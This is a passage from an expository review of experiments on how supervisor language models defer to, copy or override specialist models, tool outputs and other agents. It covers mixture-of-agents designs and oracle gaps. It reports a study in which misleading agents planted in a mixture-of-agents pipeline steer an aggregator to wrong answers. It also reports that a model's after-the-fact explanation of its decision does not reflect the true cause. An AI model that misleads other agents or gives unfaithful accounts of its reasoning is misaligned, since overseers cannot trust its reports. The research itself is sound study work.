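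A model that would notice a missing value may not question a false one. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) gave four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters math problems containing an unsupported claim. The models flagged a problem 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the calculation could use the claim, such as an invented price, than when the claim was useless, and they committed to an answer 1.5 to 2.3 times as often. A model could remark that it had no financial information in one version of an item, then use the invented price without comment in the other. Madiraju notes that using a number from the question can also be ordinary conditional reasoning, since nobody had told the models to reject it.

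### Changing a model's internal activations

To trace how a received answer affects a model's final answer, Kawada and Kellis altered the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. Most of these experiments cover one or two small models.

The first test was whether Llama-3.1-8B would copy any number it saw. Attributing the same number to an unrelated problem cut the model's acceptance rate from 86 to 33 percent, so it was responding to the number as a proposed answer. In Qwen3-8B, by contrast, the unrelated number gained more probability than the proposed one.

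They then ran these two models on pairs of prompts that differed only in the wrong value shown, and copied activations from one run into the other. In the earlier layers, copying activations at the shown number's position largely determined the result. In the last layers, activations at the position just before the answer mattered more. The changeover came 79 percent of the way through Llama-3.1-8B and 81 percent of the way through Qwen3-8B.

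In seven models, Kawada and Kellis also blocked later parts of the text from reading the shown number in a band of layers starting about 62 percent of the way through the model. The number had influenced five of the models enough for the effect to be measurable. They report that the block removed 39 to 71 percent of the influence, but in Qwen3-8B it overshot, which suggests it also disrupted other processing.

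Kawada and Kellis also studied the last-digit check, which for 4 × 28 + 15 rejects 138 but not 137. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, activations differed between values that pass this check and values that fail it. When they shifted Gemma's activations along this difference, the share of proposed values it accepted rose from 37 to 53 percent. The same shift had no effect on Llama's answers. Of the four other models they tested, three Qwen models responded weakly and Gemma-4-31B gave no interpretable result. A researcher may therefore be able to read a correct verdict from a model's activations even if that verdict does not affect the model's answer.

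They also divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B into a part associated with words the model might say and a remainder. Exchanging only the first part between runs changed no answers in either model, while exchanging the remainder had most or all of the effect of exchanging everything. When they divided Llama's activations with another standard method, both parts affected the answers, so the result depends on the method of division.

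A model's own account of its decision can also be misleading. Llama-3.1-8B accepted the shown value in 28 of 60 problems and, when asked afterward, called the value incorrect in 31. When Kawada and Kellis altered its activations so that it accepted none of the values, it called all 60 incorrect, although it had called 58 of them correct before answering. Its verdict changed to match its new answers. A supervisor's explanation of why it rejected a specialist is therefore weak evidence of what caused the rejection.

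### Clinging to an answer and giving it up too easily

In all these trials, the model had not yet given its own answer in the conversation. Another experiment shows how much a visible earlier answer can matter. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (July 2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city. They then gave it an answer supposedly from another language model, which they had invented, and said how accurate that model was, from 50 to 100 percent. In some conditions Gemma could see its own first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it.

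Across all types of advice, the model changed its first answer in 13.1 percent of cases when it could see that answer and 32.5 percent when it couldn't. With opposing advice, the figures were 39 and 85 percent. Simple copying doesn't explain the difference, because in an easier task the model usually corrected the error when the researchers replaced its first answer with a wrong one. The tendency to keep the visible answer also disappeared when they told the model that the answer came from another model.

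The same model overreacted to contradiction. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence 2.58 times as much as Bayes' rule would, while agreeing advice raised it only about 1.1 times as much. Even when an adviser was 50 percent accurate, no better than a coin toss on a question with two options, the model switched more often than not after a disagreement unless its confidence had been above about 77 percent.

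Both findings can be true because seeing its own answer makes the model too confident in it, while hearing opposing advice lowers its confidence too much. Suppose the model is 75 percent confident, and an adviser with 70 percent accuracy disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall by about 19 points, to 56 percent, so it should keep its answer. If the answer is hidden from the model, its confidence falls by 2.58 times that amount, to 27 percent, and it switches. If the answer is visible, seeing it adds about 21 points and the advice subtracts 2.0 times the correct amount, which leaves the model about 58 percent confident, and it keeps its answer. Applying these averages to a single case is crude, but it shows how two large errors can nearly cancel.

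A low prior weight could explain why the model overreacts to opposing advice but not to agreeing advice. Discounting the first opinion strengthens the effect of disagreement and weakens the effect of agreement. In the same example, a model with a prior weight of 0.4 and a boost of 4.5, about twice the correct one, would reach roughly the correct 87.5 percent after agreement but fall to 26 percent after disagreement. Neither team fitted the law to this experiment, so the match is only suggestive. Kumaran and colleagues attribute the model's clinging to its first answer to a drive for self-consistency. They suggest that training on human approval may make models too sensitive to contradiction, but they note that sycophancy alone would make a model overweight agreement too.

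GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their earlier answers when they could see them. All these models are now old, but the result suggests that a developer can change how a supervisor defers by changing what it sees. A supervisor that sees its own earlier diagnosis alongside the specialist's will tend to miss more corrections, as the models in Kim's test did, while one that can't see it may accept more of the specialist's errors.

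### Other models and longer tasks

The prior weight depends on both the model and the task, so a developer can't look it up for a new supervisor. For Llama-3.3-70B, it was 0.64 on arithmetic and 0.17 on the logic puzzles. It was below 1 in all 51 combinations of model and domain that Kawada and Kellis summarize, ranging from 0.13 to 0.69. Neither a model's size nor its results in another domain reliably predicts it. Measuring it requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial systems don't provide.

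The law also comes from short problems with exact answers, usually with one proposed answer and an instruction to reply without any reasoning. The twelve models are far smaller than today's leading ones. A supervisor that can search for evidence and compare sources may behave differently. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models given complete evidence adopted a confidently worded wrong hint in only 9.1 percent of cases, and in 5.9 percent of those they had answered correctly without the hint. In one comparison of four models, Nemotron accounted for 25 of the 33 adoptions. These models could compare the hint with documents that contained the answer, while the models solving logic puzzles had only the puzzle and the proposed solution, and could not work through the conditions before replying.

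## Experiments with specialist models that make their own mistakes

A specialist model that makes its own mistakes has a real error rate and real error patterns, so researchers can compare the supervisor's results with the best available choice. When researchers plant every error, they also decide how reliable the tool is, so their results can't show how often a supervisor should follow a real tool.

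Three studies from 2026 used specialists of this kind, and the supervisors went wrong in different ways. In one study, small agents copied a specialist that was better than themselves. In another, much stronger agents copied specialists that were far worse than themselves. In the third, most of the models rejected many of the corrections that a good specialist offered.

### Agents that copied a graph network

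Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small agents a graph neural network as a tool. A network of this type classifies an item by combining its features with those of the items linked to it. The items were papers in a citation network of 169,000, and the task was to assign a paper to one of 40 subjects. Wang and Vemuri compared four arrangements:

- an agent that could call the graph network, which returned a subject and its confidence in it
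- an agent that could instead look up as many as ten linked papers and see the subjects of those in the training data
- the graph network alone
- an agent with no tool, which had only the paper's title and abstract

The table gives the accuracy of each arrangement with Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model in the study. It groups the papers by how many of their linked papers share their subject, a figure the agents never saw. The oracle is right whenever at least one of the three agents is right.

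| Linked papers with the same subject | Agent with graph network | Graph network alone | Agent with lookup | Agent with no tool | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30% | 29% | 30% | 13% | 16% | 41% |
| 30 to 70% | 44% | 44% | 40% | 20% | 62% |
| 70% or more | 71% | 71% | 81% | 42% | 93% |

The agent's answer matched the graph network's on 97.6 percent of papers in the first two groups and 99.2 percent in the third, differing on about 14 of the 750 papers. The agent's answers matched the ones it gave without a tool only 17 to 37 percent of the time.

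The agent could also have called a tool that returned an anomaly score. A higher score was described as a sign that the network was more likely to be wrong about the paper. The agent was allowed six tool calls per paper, but in 83 percent of cases it made exactly one, read the label and answered, so even a good warning would have gone unused. This score might not have helped much anyway, since selection rules that Wang and Vemuri built from other signals, including the network's confidence, recovered at most about a third of the gap to the oracle.

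Wang and Vemuri aptly call the agent a parrot, but copying the graph network was mostly a sensible policy. Averaged over the three groups, the agent was right 26 percent of the time without a tool, and the network was right 48 percent of the time. An agent that can't tell which of its own answers are right should follow the network every time.

The 12 to 22 point gap to the oracle also overstates the effect of bad judgment. The oracle can pick answers from the agent with the lookup tool, but the agent with the graph network didn't have that tool, so it could not have produced the answers that beat the network by 10 points in the bottom row. Part of the gap therefore comes from the designer's mistake of giving the agent the wrong tool for those papers.

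Agreement with the graph network rose with the size of the model, from 60 percent at 1.5 billion parameters to 97 percent at 3 billion and 98 percent at 7 billion. A model with half a billion could barely call the tool. The first increase was an improvement rather than a sign of growing gullibility, because the 1.5-billion model was 12 to 28 points less accurate than the network it often contradicted. From 3 to 7 billion, agreement hardly changed, but the gap to the oracle grew from 12 to 22 points in the group with the most same-subject links. The larger model had become better at the alternatives but still gave the graph network's answers when it had access to them.

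Near-total copying may be partly specific to the Qwen family. With the same instructions in English, Mistral-7B agreed with the graph network in 53 percent of cases and OLMo-2-7B in 60 percent, compared with 98 percent for Qwen. But both were less accurate than the network. Mistral was right on 32 percent of the papers and OLMo on 36 percent, while the network was right on 49 percent.

The main result held up on a second network, made of Wikipedia articles about computer science, where agreement was 96 to 100 percent. But all these models are small and old, and the prompt told them to call tools to gather evidence before answering, so the number of calls shows obedience more than trust. The agent chose what to do with the label afterward, although an agent told to gather evidence may reasonably treat one label as enough.

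### Strong agents that used weaker specialists

Copying a specialist that is usually better does little harm, but *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) included a task on which copying does a lot of harm. The agents wrote and ran their own code on a machine that held several published specialist models, each with a short note that named the model and linked to its paper and code. The instructions said that these models "may or may not be relevant" and that deciding whether to use them was part of the job.

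On three of the four main tasks, the agent needed the specialist. In one, predicting how RNA molecules fold, the specialist scored 0.735 and the agent's underlying language model scored zero. The fourth task was 152 multiple-choice astronomy questions, and its specialist was AstroSage-8B, an astronomy language model that general models have since overtaken. AstroSage scored 67.1 percent and the agent's language model scored 96.7 percent on its own, so the agent should have answered the questions without AstroSage.

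The agents used AstroSage in 99.8 percent of 2,160 runs. Their average accuracy was 68.5 percent, or about 104 right answers out of 152, compared with the 147 they would have gotten by answering directly.

Wiedmann and colleagues varied how much the agents were told, how they reasoned, how much time they had and how large the model was, and none of these changes came close to fixing the problem. Agents used AstroSage in almost all runs, even when the task description didn't mention it. Giving them full instructions for running it lowered accuracy from about 71 to 62 percent. The largest of three Qwen3.5 models averaged 71.5 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5, in a separate set of runs, averaged 67.9 percent. A tool that scored the agents' answers on request barely helped.

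The same thing happened on 150 questions from US medical licensing exams. The language model alone scored 94 percent, and the specialist, BioMistral-7B, scored 42 percent. In all 180 runs, the language model used BioMistral and adopted its answers without correcting any. The best valid run scored 49 percent.

Wiedmann and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The agents may assume that a specialist must outperform a generalist, which would resemble deference to authority. Or they may explore too little and never test what they could do on their own. The second explanation has some support in the logs, which show that the agents read AstroSage's local documentation in 98.6 percent of runs but opened a page it linked to in only 5 percent.

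A small test would have been enough to raise doubts about AstroSage. With accuracies of 96.7 and 67.1 percent, the two models must disagree on at least about 30 percent of the questions. If the agent had answered 20 questions itself and compared its answers with AstroSage's, it could have expected about six disagreements. It was good enough at astronomy that it could probably have seen that AstroSage was usually wrong in those cases.

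The instructions may also have contributed to the problem. They told the agent that some tasks would need expertise it might lack, and that it should ground its method in authoritative sources "rather than guessing". An agent could easily take this to mean that running a published model counts as research and answering from memory counts as guessing. Nobody has tested the same task without those lines.

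This failure also differs in timing from the graph network's. The astronomy agent decided once to run the specialist on the whole set. After that it had no reason to look at individual answers, and it never had an answer of its own that AstroSage could contradict.

### Supervisors that rejected corrections

Kim found the opposite failure in the fault-diagnosis test mentioned earlier. The main experiment used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a chemical plant, with 25 runs of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults. Seven language models received a definition of each fault and a numerical summary comparing 52 plant variables with their normal values. The specialist was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that Kim had fitted to 300 other runs.

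The models averaged 64.67 percent alone and 77.43 percent with the specialist. The specialist alone scored 83.33 percent, and the selector oracle scored 92.76 percent. The specialist clearly helped the models, but the combination still scored 5.9 points lower than the specialist alone, with an error range of 0.7 to 12.0 points.

Most of the loss came from missed corrections. The seven models missed 140 of 295 possible corrections and made 15 harmful acceptances in 99 chances. Individual models differed greatly, and the table lists them in order of their accuracy alone.

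| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with specialist | Corrections accepted | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
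| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Claude Sonnet 5 was the least accurate model alone but had the best final score. It copied the specialist almost every time and finished with one more correct answer than the specialist. Claude Opus 5.5 was exactly as accurate as the specialist and accepted none of its 15 corrections. Opus 5.5 and the specialist did not always fail on the same runs, so a perfect choice between their answers would have been right in 140 of the 150 runs.

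GLM-5.3 was arguably the best judge of the seven. It kept all its right answers and accepted about half of the corrections, so its two rates add up to 152 percent, well above the 100 expected from random choices. Opus scored exactly 100. GLM-5.3 still didn't get a good result, because it was weak alone and rejecting corrections hurt its score badly. It would have scored 11 points higher by copying the specialist blindly.

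The specialist's mistakes had a pattern that a supervisor could have used. It was right on 114 of the 125 faulty runs but on only 11 of the 25 normal ones, because it often raised false alarms. The language models alone raised false alarms in under 5 percent of normal runs. Of the 99 cases in which only the language model was right, 94 were false alarms by the specialist, and the models resisted 80 of them. Resisting the specialist helped in those cases but did harm elsewhere. A supervisor with a record of the specialist's errors could have doubted it mainly when the plant looked normal and trusted it more about which fault had occurred. These supervisors had no such record and weren't told how accurate the specialist was.

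Kim's prompt also gave the models a reason to discount the specialist's diagnosis. It introduced the diagnosis under the heading "CASE-SPECIFIC PRIOR (not itself physical evidence)", which Kim acknowledges may have encouraged the models to favor the plant data. An earlier line made this worse by telling them to use only the evidence and the reference material. A model that took both lines literally would ignore the specialist completely, as Opus did. The models may therefore have missed some corrections because they were following the prompt, and they might accept more under a neutral one. But Sonnet, given the same prompt, copied nearly all of the specialist's diagnoses.

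The 9.4-point gap between the specialist and the oracle is probably larger than a developer should expect with an ordinary classifier, because of how Kim chose the specialist. Kim considered only classifiers that made enough errors and disagreed with the language models often enough for the combination to be worth studying, then preferred the one that left more cases in which only a language model was right. The models' deficit against the specialist didn't depend on this one classifier. With a random forest, which scored 84.0 percent alone, the models averaged 78.2 percent and missed 116 of 272 corrections.

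### Vibrating bearings

Kim also tested the seven models on three public collections of bearing vibrations, with random forests as the specialists. These results are much less clear. In 22 comparisons, the language model was competent enough and the specialist made enough errors for the result to be informative. The combination was clearly worse than the better source in three of them and clearly better in one, and the other 18 showed no clear difference.

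All four clear results came from the XJTU-SY collection, in which bearings ran until they failed. Qwen 3.8 beat the better source by 15.9 points in one comparison. Opus did worse than the better source by 25.0 points in one comparison and 13.6 in another, and Sonnet did worse by 19.3 points in one. Qwen's single success is weak evidence that it combines sources well, because the collection has only 11 bearings and chance alone might produce about one clear result in 22 comparisons.

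On the Case Western Reserve bearings, the combination scored below the better source in all 28 estimates. The two specialists made only three and six errors in 72 cases, so a supervisor had very few chances to be right by changing their answers. When a specialist is this accurate, the supervisor should usually accept its diagnosis.

Missed corrections were the main error in the chemical plant, but Kim reports that no one direction of error prevailed for the bearings. Kim also says the experiments don't explain why models follow advice too much in some settings and too little in others.

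### Correct tool results that models ignored

Two other studies looked for the same kind of failure with ordinary tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that write and run Python programs while solving math problems. In one example, the model had to find the smallest squared distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. Its program returned the correct answer, 17, but the model answered 18, the result its own reasoning had reached.

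Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". The tool's result is right, but the model follows its own contradictory reasoning to a wrong answer. They used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions. Between 40 and 60 percent of the wrong ones contained a conflict between the reasoning and the program's output, and in over half of the conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. In a closer analysis of four models on four sets of problems, "Tool Ignored" made up at least 15 percent of the errors in every combination.

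These are shares of the errors, so they make this kind of error look more common than it is. If a model solves 55 percent of its problems, 15 percent of its errors is about 7 percent of all the problems. Doubting a program's output can also be reasonable, because the model wrote the program, which may solve the wrong problem. The figures don't show how often the models were right to reject an output. One of the prompts told the model that it could choose whether to believe the result.

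*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) found that models rarely ignore a tool's result when the tool supplies a fact. The test gave 19 models 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each question required a tool, and the tool returned a value that contradicted what a model would probably remember. Seventeen models called the tool and then ignored its value on 0.7 to 5.5 percent of the questions, while Llama-3.1-70B did so on 11 percent and Llama-3.1-8B on 30 percent. Every model except Llama-3.1-8B more often failed to call the tool at all, with rates from 12 to 29 percent.

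How often models ignored the tool's result also depended on the subject. The median rate among the 17 models was 12 percent in finance and under 1 percent in cybersecurity, measured by a stricter automatic rule that can mistake a paraphrase for an ignored result. Soni suggests that models have plausible memories of things like share prices, which compete with the tool's figure.

To a model, this benchmark is hard to tell apart from the tests with planted errors, because in both a tool returns a value that contradicts the model's memory. Soni counts following the tool as success, whereas Yang and colleagues count it as failure. A model that always followed its tools would do very well on Soni's test and terribly on the planted-error test, so a low rate of ignored results isn't evidence of good judgment. It may result from the same habit that produced the high adoption rates.

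### Why some supervisors copied and others overrode

No study varied the likely causes together, so the explanation is a fairly loose inference from comparing experiments that differ in many ways.

| Study | What the supervisor had of its own | What the instructions said | How the output arrived | Typical behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Vemuri | Title and abstract (26% right alone) | Gather evidence with tools first | Reply to a tool call | Copied |
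| Wiedmann and colleagues, astronomy | The full questions (97% right alone) | The models may or may not be relevant | Output of the agent's own code | Copied |
| Kim, chemical plant | 52 plant variables (65% right alone) | A prior, not physical evidence | One line in the prompt | Often overrode |
| Xu and colleagues | Its own working | Varied by model | Output of the model's own code | Often overrode in a conflict |

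A supervisor that has its own evidence in view can compare the specialist's output with it. Kim's models had the plant data directly above the specialist's diagnosis, and the mathematics models had pages of their own working. The agent with the graph network had only an abstract that it could seldom classify. The astronomy agents also had everything they needed to answer, but they ran the specialist before forming any answers, so no conflict arose. Whether the supervisor has already worked on the case when the output arrives may therefore matter more than whether it could have. Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model tends to keep an answer it can see is consistent with this.

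The description of the specialist is the other plausible cause. Kim's prompt played the specialist down, while the prompt for the graph network presented tools as the way to get evidence. Experiments that change only the label find an effect. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, found that four models conformed more to answers from supposed human experts than to answers from other language models, even when the experts were wrong. But the effect can be small. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), calling a disagreeing source an expert, instead of an assistant consulted earlier that day, made GPT-4o-mini reverse its answer 3.0 percentage points more often and GPT-5.6-terra 3.6 points more often. A label alone is unlikely to explain the difference between copying 98 percent of outputs and rejecting nearly half of the corrections. An instruction to use only the evidence could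 have a much larger effect, since models are trained to follow instructions.

Findings on the effect of model strength appear to conflict. Agreement with the graph network rose as the models grew, but among Kim's seven models, those that were better alone generally accepted a smaller share of the corrections. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study with planted errors, fits Kim's pattern. A corrupted tool lowered accuracy by 75.0 points for the model that was weakest without the tool, and by 35.3, 15.0 and 5.6 points for progressively stronger models.

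These results are consistent if a model's strength includes both its ability to use tools and its skill at the task itself. A very small model struggles to call a tool and report what it returned, so making the model larger raises agreement at first. Once a model can do that reliably, skill at the task gives it grounds to disagree. The 7-billion-parameter model was still much worse than the graph network, so few of its disagreements would have been useful. Skill alone doesn't guarantee independence, however, since the astronomy agents were skilled and still didn't ignore AstroSage.

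Working in an agent loop may also encourage copying. An agent is likely to treat an output it requested as the answer to its request, whereas a model given a diagnosis in its prompt never asked for one. Yang and colleagues found a similar gap in arithmetic, where models adopted far more false numbers from a code tool than from background text. But the loop can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Xu and colleagues studied also ran their own code in a loop and often overrode its results.

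A model's tendency to copy or override others also isn't fixed. In a separate bearing test, Kim gave the models a wrong diagnosis attributed to an engineer who had inspected the machine. On cases they had got right alone, Qwen 3.8 abandoned about two thirds of its answers and Sonnet about a tenth, beyond their ordinary inconsistency. In the chemical plant, Qwen had kept all 15 of its right answers, while Sonnet had kept 3 of 12. The rates aren't directly comparable because the tasks, evidence and wording all differed, and the samples are small. Still, a developer who had tested the two models on bearings would have wrongly chosen Sonnet as the more independent supervisor for the plant.

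None of the supervisors had a record of how often its specialist had been right on similar cases. *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?* (2026) makes a similar complaint about medical agents, whose tools are often error-prone AI models that contradict one another. Without a record, a supervisor has to judge the specialist by its name, the wording of the prompt, and its confidence in its own answer. Those cues favored AstroSage, which was usually worse than the agent, and counted against Kim's classifier, which was usually better than the models it advised.

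## Experiments in which one model combines or chooses among many

When several models answer the same question and disagree, a supervisor can tell that at least one is wrong, even if it has no record of how often each is right. It then has to choose one of their answers or write a new one from the parts it accepts.

### Mixture-of-agents

The best-known method of this kind is mixture-of-agents. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arrange the models in layers:

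1. Several models, the proposers, answer the user's question independently.
2. Each model in a middle layer reads the question and all the proposers' answers, then writes an improved answer.
3. A single model, the aggregator, reads the question and the middle layer's answers, then writes the final text.

The prompt for the second and third steps warns the model that some of the answers may be biased or incorrect and tells it to evaluate them critically instead of copying them. The prompt contains no information about how accurate each source is.

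The main version of mixture-of-agents used six open models in the first two layers and Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator. Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 typical user requests. A judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one from an earlier version of GPT-4, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested system wins, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers. Mixture-of-agents scored 65.1 percent. GPT-4o, the previous leader, scored 57.5 percent, and the best of the six open models scored 51.3 percent on its own. All these models are now obsolete.

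Whether combining answers helped depended on the aggregator. In a two-layer version with the same six proposers, Qwen1.5-110B scored 61.3 percent as the aggregator, Mixtral-8x22B 48.4, Llama-3-70B 45.0 and dbrx-instruct 41.5. One of the proposers, WizardLM, scored 51.3 percent on its own, so using its answers unchanged would have scored higher than using any of the last three aggregators. WizardLM was the most useful proposer but reached only 52.9 percent as an aggregator, which suggests that writing good answers and merging other models' answers are different skills.

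### One misleading agent among seven

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested how well mixture-of-agents withstands agents that mislead. They used a 3-3-1 arrangement, with three proposers, three agents in the middle layer and one aggregator.

Their first test had 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The researchers told the honest agents the right answer and asked them to argue for it without stating it. The aggregator could read these arguments but not the passage. In the most severe case, the researchers also split the passage among the agents and used Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator. Mixtral answered 37.9 percent of the questions correctly without help and 92.8 percent with honest agents. When one of the three middle-layer agents argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, accuracy fell to 44.3 percent.

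The aggregator could not check an argument against the passage, so it had little basis for overriding any agent. It did have one clue, since two of the three reports it read came from honest agents. When Wolf and colleagues removed the misleading report, accuracy rose by 45 points, even though the aggregator also lost that agent's part of the passage. The false argument therefore reduced accuracy far more than the missing information did.

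The results were milder when every agent except the aggregator could read the whole passage. The table shows how accurate three sizes of Llama 3.1 were as the aggregator. A "mistaken" agent received a wrong answer and argued for it as an honest agent would. A "misleading" agent also attacked the right answer and could invent its arguments.

| Aggregator size (parameters) | No reports | All agents honest | One mistaken | One misleading | Three misleading |
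|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% | 23.0% |
| 70 billion | 46.2% | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% | 39.2% |
| 405 billion | 45.9% | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% | 43.0% |

The mistaken agent, which is closer to an ordinary faulty specialist, lowered the two larger aggregators' scores by less than 2 points. Larger aggregators were also less affected by the misleading agent, although most of the improvement came between 8 and 70 billion parameters. When three of the six agents were misleading, all three aggregators did worse than they would have with no reports.

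Being able to check the passage didn't always help. In another run with the 70-billion-parameter aggregator, Wolf and colleagues made all three proposers misleading and kept the middle layer honest. The middle-layer agents could read the passage and knew the right answer, but accuracy still fell to 23.2 percent. They must have repeated much of the proposers' false argument in their reports.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the aggregator receives the user's whole request and can answer it alone. Llama-3.1-70B had a win rate of 38.1 percent by itself and 49.2 percent as the aggregator of honest agents. One misleading agent in the middle layer reduced that to 37.9 percent, slightly below the model's win rate alone. Larger aggregators had higher win rates, but the misleading agent lowered them by about as much as it did for smaller ones. A developer therefore can't count on a larger supervisor to resist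 bad advice on open-ended requests, even if it does so on multiple-choice questions.

### Quality against diversity

Honest agents can also lower the quality of the final answer if some of them are weak. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared the mixed method with Self-MoA, in which the aggregator reads several answers from the best model. The answers differ because a language model chooses its words partly at random. With the same aggregator, six answers from WizardLM gave a win rate of 65.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1 percent for the original mixture of six models.

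Wang and colleagues had found the opposite. In their test, combining answers from six different models scored 61.3 percent, while combining six answers from one model scored 56.7 percent. They did not say which model that was, and Li and colleagues suspect it was a weaker one.

Li and colleagues then took three small models, one general, one for code and one for mathematics, and tried 13 mixtures of them on a test of each kind. On each test, six answers from the best model for that test beat all 13 mixtures. The coding model scored 49.5 percent alone on the code test, while the mixtures scored between 37 and 47 percent. The general model, which combined the answers, would have scored higher on that test by copying the coding model.

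This advantage depends on knowing which model suits the question. When Li and colleagues pooled the three tests and used the same proposers for all of them, two of the mixtures beat repeated answers from the best single model, but only by 0.17 and 0.35 points.

To separate the two influences, they fitted a line to the results of about 70 mixtures on each test:

accuracy = α × quality + β × diversity + γ

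Quality is the average accuracy of the proposers, and diversity measures how much their answers differ. Across the three tests, an increase of one standard deviation in quality was associated with a gain of 2.6, 4.5 and 4.7 points (α), and the same increase in diversity with a gain of 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8 (β). More diversity helped at a given quality, but adding a weaker model to increase diversity often lowered accuracy overall. In one experiment, the aggregator had already combined 30 answers from a single model. Adding an equally accurate model raised accuracy by about 2 points, and adding one that was 5 points less accurate lowered it by more than 1.5.

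A supervisor choosing between two models can improve on the better one only where the better one is wrong. If both models are right 80 percent of the time, perfect choices could add up to 20 points of accuracy, but if one is right 90 percent of the time and the other 70, they could add at most 10. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) gives the general rule that, at a fixed average accuracy, each extra point of difference in accuracy between the two models lowers the largest possible gain by half a point.

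Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, argue that the dispute over mixing turns on how the supervisor combines the answers. Let M be the average quality of a team's answers, O the average quality of the best answer to each question, and s the supervisor's skill at picking it, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for a perfect one. They assume that the expected quality is

s × O + (1 − s) × M

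The diverse team beats the best single model, whose quality is B, exactly when s > (B − M) / (O − M). Suppose the best model scores 80, the team averages 70 (M), and the best of the team's answers averages 90 (O). The supervisor then needs a skill (s) above 0.5, and a supervisor with less skill should use the best model alone.

The experiment tested this idea on 42 open-ended tasks, including code reviews, stories and policy questions. Language models judged each result against a single answer from Claude Opus, so a win rate of 50 percent means no improvement.

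| Team | How the system produced its answer | Win rate | Win rate with independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A panel of three judges picked one | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| The same three | The three models voted | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| The same three | Claude Sonnet blended all three | 17.9% | 31.2% |
| Claude Opus three times | The panel picked one | 51.2% | 50.0% |

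The first column of win rates exaggerates the benefit of picking, because the judges who picked an answer also scored it. The last column comes from two models that had no part in the picking. The advantage is much smaller there, but picking still beat blending.

Wang and colleagues had found the opposite, that blending beat picking. The choice of aggregator may explain the difference. Claude Sonnet was rewriting answers from Claude Opus, a larger model, and the weaker aggregators in the original tests also produced text worse than their best source. Maryanskyy and colleagues tested only one aggregator, so their result doesn't show that blending fails in general.

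Later comparisons support mixing when the models are about equally good. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, matched models by accuracy and found that answers from three different models beat three answers from the best one by 2.7 points on average. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across data splits, and on a mathematics test it was too small to distinguish from chance. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that, on formal logic problems, a mixture of models beat the same number of agents all running the best single model. Chen also took a majority vote in every possible trio from a pool of 15 models, without matching the models by accuracy. On the harder of two tests, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member.

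### Possible gains and realized gains

The selector oracle, which is right whenever any source is right, often scores much higher than any real method can with the same pool of models. *RE-PRESENT* (2026) tested several ways of combining small open models on seven multiple-choice benchmarks. The best reached 80.3 percent with one group of models and 86.7 percent with a larger-sized group, while the oracles reached 92.9 and 95.4 percent.

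Chen tried to capture this kind of gap with routers, programs that choose a model before any model has answered. In a pool of 15 models on a mix of tests, the best model was right 92.3 percent of the time and the oracle 96.7 percent. On questions held back from training, a trained router scored 90.6 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for always using the best model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three stronger routers did no better. One of them, GPT-5-mini, received each question with a short description of every model's strengths and chose the best overall model every time. This policy is sensible for a supervisor with no better information, but it gains nothing from the other models.

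A supervisor that reads the answers before choosing has more information, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) used one model to generate 594 sets of answers to hard science questions. The first answer was right in 283 sets, and in another 18 the first was wrong but a later one was right. A language model that chose among the answers made 5 of these 18 corrections and replaced 15 of the 283 right answers with wrong ones. Always keeping the first answer would have produced 10 more right answers. With so few corrections available, the selector needed to replace fewer than 2 percent of the right answers to do better than that, but it replaced 5.3 percent.

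A selector trained on answers of known correctness can do somewhat better. In *Wavering Oracles* (2026), a selector choosing among seven models was right 96.2 percent of the time on types of question it had not seen in training, compared with 95.3 percent for the best single model and 99.8 percent for the oracle. Taking the most common answer scored 7.6 points lower than the selector, which also put it below the best single model.

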